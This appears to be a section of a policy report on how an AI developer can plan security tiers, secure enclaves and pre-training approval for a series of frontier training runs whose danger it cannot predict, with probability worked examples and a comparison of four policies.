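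A company that can't tell whether its next model will be dangerous may still be able to tell that one of its next ten will be. Suppose the imaginary company plans ten frontier runs, one after another, and each has a 10 percent chance of crossing a threshold that calls for SL4. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them crosses is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore

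1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent

An expensive building would be hard to justify for one run that has a 10 percent chance of needing it, but much easier if the company has a 65 percent chance of needing it within two and a half years. The company also wouldn't have to guess which run will cross the threshold.

But a company's runs aren't independent. They share methods, data, staff and often the help of the previous model. If the company discovers a much better training method, every later run benefits. As a simple example, suppose that there is a 20 percent chance that the company has such a method, in which case each run has a 40 percent chance of crossing. Otherwise each has a 2.5 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent per run, but the chance that at least one run crosses is

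0.2 × (1 − 0.6^10) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975^10) = 38 percent

| How the ten runs are related | Chance that at least one crosses | Average number that cross, if any do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 65% | 1.5 |
| Partly linked, as in the example | 38% | 2.6 |
| All cross or none do | 10% | 10 |

Correlation between runs makes it less likely that the company will need SL4 at all, but more likely that it will need SL4 for several models at once. A building designed for one dangerous model might then be too small. Correlation also makes the first dangerous model a useful warning about the others. In the example, once one run has crossed the threshold, the chance that any other run will cross it rises from 10 percent to about 33 percent, so the company should raise its protection for the rest without waiting for their tests.

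If either all the runs cross or none do, planning for ten runs together is no easier than planning for one. That case is unrealistic if models keep improving, because later models are then more likely to cross than earlier ones. Suppose the first run has a 1 percent chance of crossing, the chance rises by 2 percentage points with each run to 19 percent for the tenth, and the runs are otherwise independent. The chance that at least one crosses is about 66 percent, almost the same as before, but the later runs carry more of the risk.

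This matters because a secure building takes 12 to 18 months to construct. If the company orders one when the first run starts, it will have finished four to six runs before the building opens. The chance that at least one of those runs has crossed the threshold is 34 to 47 percent if each run has a steady 10 percent chance, and 15 to 31 percent with the rising chances. Starting early helps in both cases, but the company is more likely to be ready in time if the risk rises gradually.

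The number of large runs is also growing. Epoch AI projects that by 2030, tens to hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold about five times its estimate for GPT-4. The projection covers all developers, and not every such model will be dangerous, but companies will increasingly need to plan security for a steady stream of runs.

### Approval before training

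A government could decide before a training run starts whether its security is adequate. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed such a system for the United States, modeled on how its aviation regulator approves new types of aircraft. A company would need a "Training Authorization" before starting a run above a certain size. It would have to give the regulator details of the model, a schedule and estimates of how the model's abilities would develop, and the regulator would verify that agreed security measures were in place. The proposal required a check before training as well as before release, partly because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

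OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and RAND's, Jason Matheny, had both spoken in favor of licensing to the US Senate in 2023. But the only federal rules then in force required companies to report on very large runs, and no existing model was large enough to be covered. President Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules in January 2025. The laws that followed in California, New York and the European Union don't require developers to get permission before starting a run.

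Companies' voluntary commitments have weakened too. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the original promise in companies' safety policies to pause development if protections fell behind. Anthropic gave up its general commitment to do so in February 2026. Each company now decides for itself how to protect a run whose results it can't predict.

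### Four policies for one company

Suppose the imaginary company currently protects its frontier runs at SL3 and everything else at SL2. Each of its ten runs uses 14,000 of the company's 20,000 chips for three months and is followed by a month of tests. The company has four ways to handle the chance that a run needs SL4.

| Policy | Shared dependencies that stay exposed | What has to be ready beforehand | Cost to research |
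| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the tier after tests | All of them until the tests end, and afterwards any that the company hasn't upgraded | Somewhere secure to move the model, and a rehearsed plan for moving it | Very little, then a sudden interruption |
| Set the tier at launch from a forecast | Administrators, logins, scheduler and storage, unless the company upgrades them too | A way of forecasting, and separate approvals, keys and data limits | Strict rules for some runs, most of them harmless |
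| Raise the baseline for everyone | None below SL4, though every project still relies on the same systems | SL4 across the whole company | Strict rules for every project, all the time |
| Send every uncertain run to an enclave | Suppliers, incoming code and data, staff, and systems that runs share inside the enclave | A secure building, 14,000 chips and vetted staff | Strict rules for all frontier runs, at least until tests end |

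Raising the tier after tests is the cheapest policy as long as no model turns out to be dangerous. Painter gives a good argument for tying security to test results. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on such a rule, since it costs little if dangerous abilities never appear. Painter also argues that it encourages companies to hire security staff earlier, because executives can see that poor security might one day delay their next model.

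This argument works only if the company prepares SL4 before tests show that a model needs it. If SL4 is ready, a dangerous model spends four months under weaker protection, three in training and one in testing. If SL4 takes another six months to set up, the model spends ten months under weaker protection. If the runs are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that this happens to at least one of the ten models. The company may then have to stop work to move the model, as OpenAI did with many Astra jobs.

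Nevo proposes that the government pay for small prototype sites that could run models but not pretrain them. These could serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out after training to be critical. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so such sites could open sooner and cost less than full SL5 data centers, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. They wouldn't help if a thief had already copied the weights during training.

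Tests are also becoming less useful as a trigger. Painter warned in early 2025 that it was getting harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because models kept completing tasks that testers had designed to be too hard for them. He suggested that companies might need other triggers, such as how people use a model or reports of incidents, which usually come even later than test results.

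If the company sets each run's tier at launch, it protects the weights from the first checkpoint, provided that its forecast is right. Suppose one run in ten is dangerous, and the forecast flags 80 percent of dangerous runs and 20 percent of harmless ones. Over ten runs, the company would on average put 2.6 in the higher tier, of which 0.8 would be dangerous. About 70 percent of the runs under the stricter rules would therefore not need them, and the forecast would still miss one dangerous run in five. *Certified Safe* warns that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and forecasts based on smaller runs are likely to miss these.

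The company could avoid most misses by flagging any run that it can't confidently call safe, but it would then flag nearly every frontier run. RAND says that security measures might apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed, and Anthropic did something close to this when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed it. Even a good forecast is of little use on a shared cluster unless a company has also upgraded the systems that the run shares.

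If the company instead raises its baseline, it doesn't need forecasts or tests to decide how to protect a run, and every shared system is at least as secure as the runs that rely on it. This is realistic at SL3, where Anthropic's experience suggests that a large company can bear the burden. Small companies would find it harder. One person told Painter that a team of 30 might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. At SL4, everyone at the imaginary company, including the people who maintain the spam filter, would have to give up many of the tools they use every day to protect a model that has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

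An enclave confines those rules to the people working on frontier runs. It also deals with the timing problem, because every uncertain run starts under strong protection, which the company relaxes only after the tests. But the enclave has to be big enough for training, and each run uses 14,000 chips, or 70 percent of the company's cluster. A new run would begin while the company was still testing the previous model, so at times two models would share the enclave, along with its logins, administrators and code-signing system.

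The company also has to get the decision to relax security right, because it can't fully undo it. Once it has copied a model to the ordinary cluster and to customers' machines, moving it back into the enclave leaves the company with the same problem as raising the tier after tests. If the tests wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten, each run has a 1 percent chance of producing a dangerous model that leaves the enclave, and over ten runs the chance of this happening at least once is about 10 percent. That is much lower than the 65 percent chance of leaving a dangerous model less protected during training and testing, but it depends on tests that Painter and Anthropic both describe as increasingly difficult to interpret.

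A harmless model can also become dangerous after it leaves the enclave, if the company trains it further or gives it better tools. The company would have to test it again after each major change, and do any further training inside the enclave if it wasn't confident of the result. Some companies may prefer never to relax protection, much as Anthropic now promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards.

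None of this protects runs before the enclave opens. If the imaginary company orders its building on the day the first run begins, at least the first four models will train on the ordinary cluster. To protect those models, the company has to rely on a capability forecast for each run and on how far it has already upgraded its administrators' accounts, logins and storage. It can do much of that upgrading within the first few runs, and it will still need the secure accounts and logins when it starts moving staff and code into the enclave.
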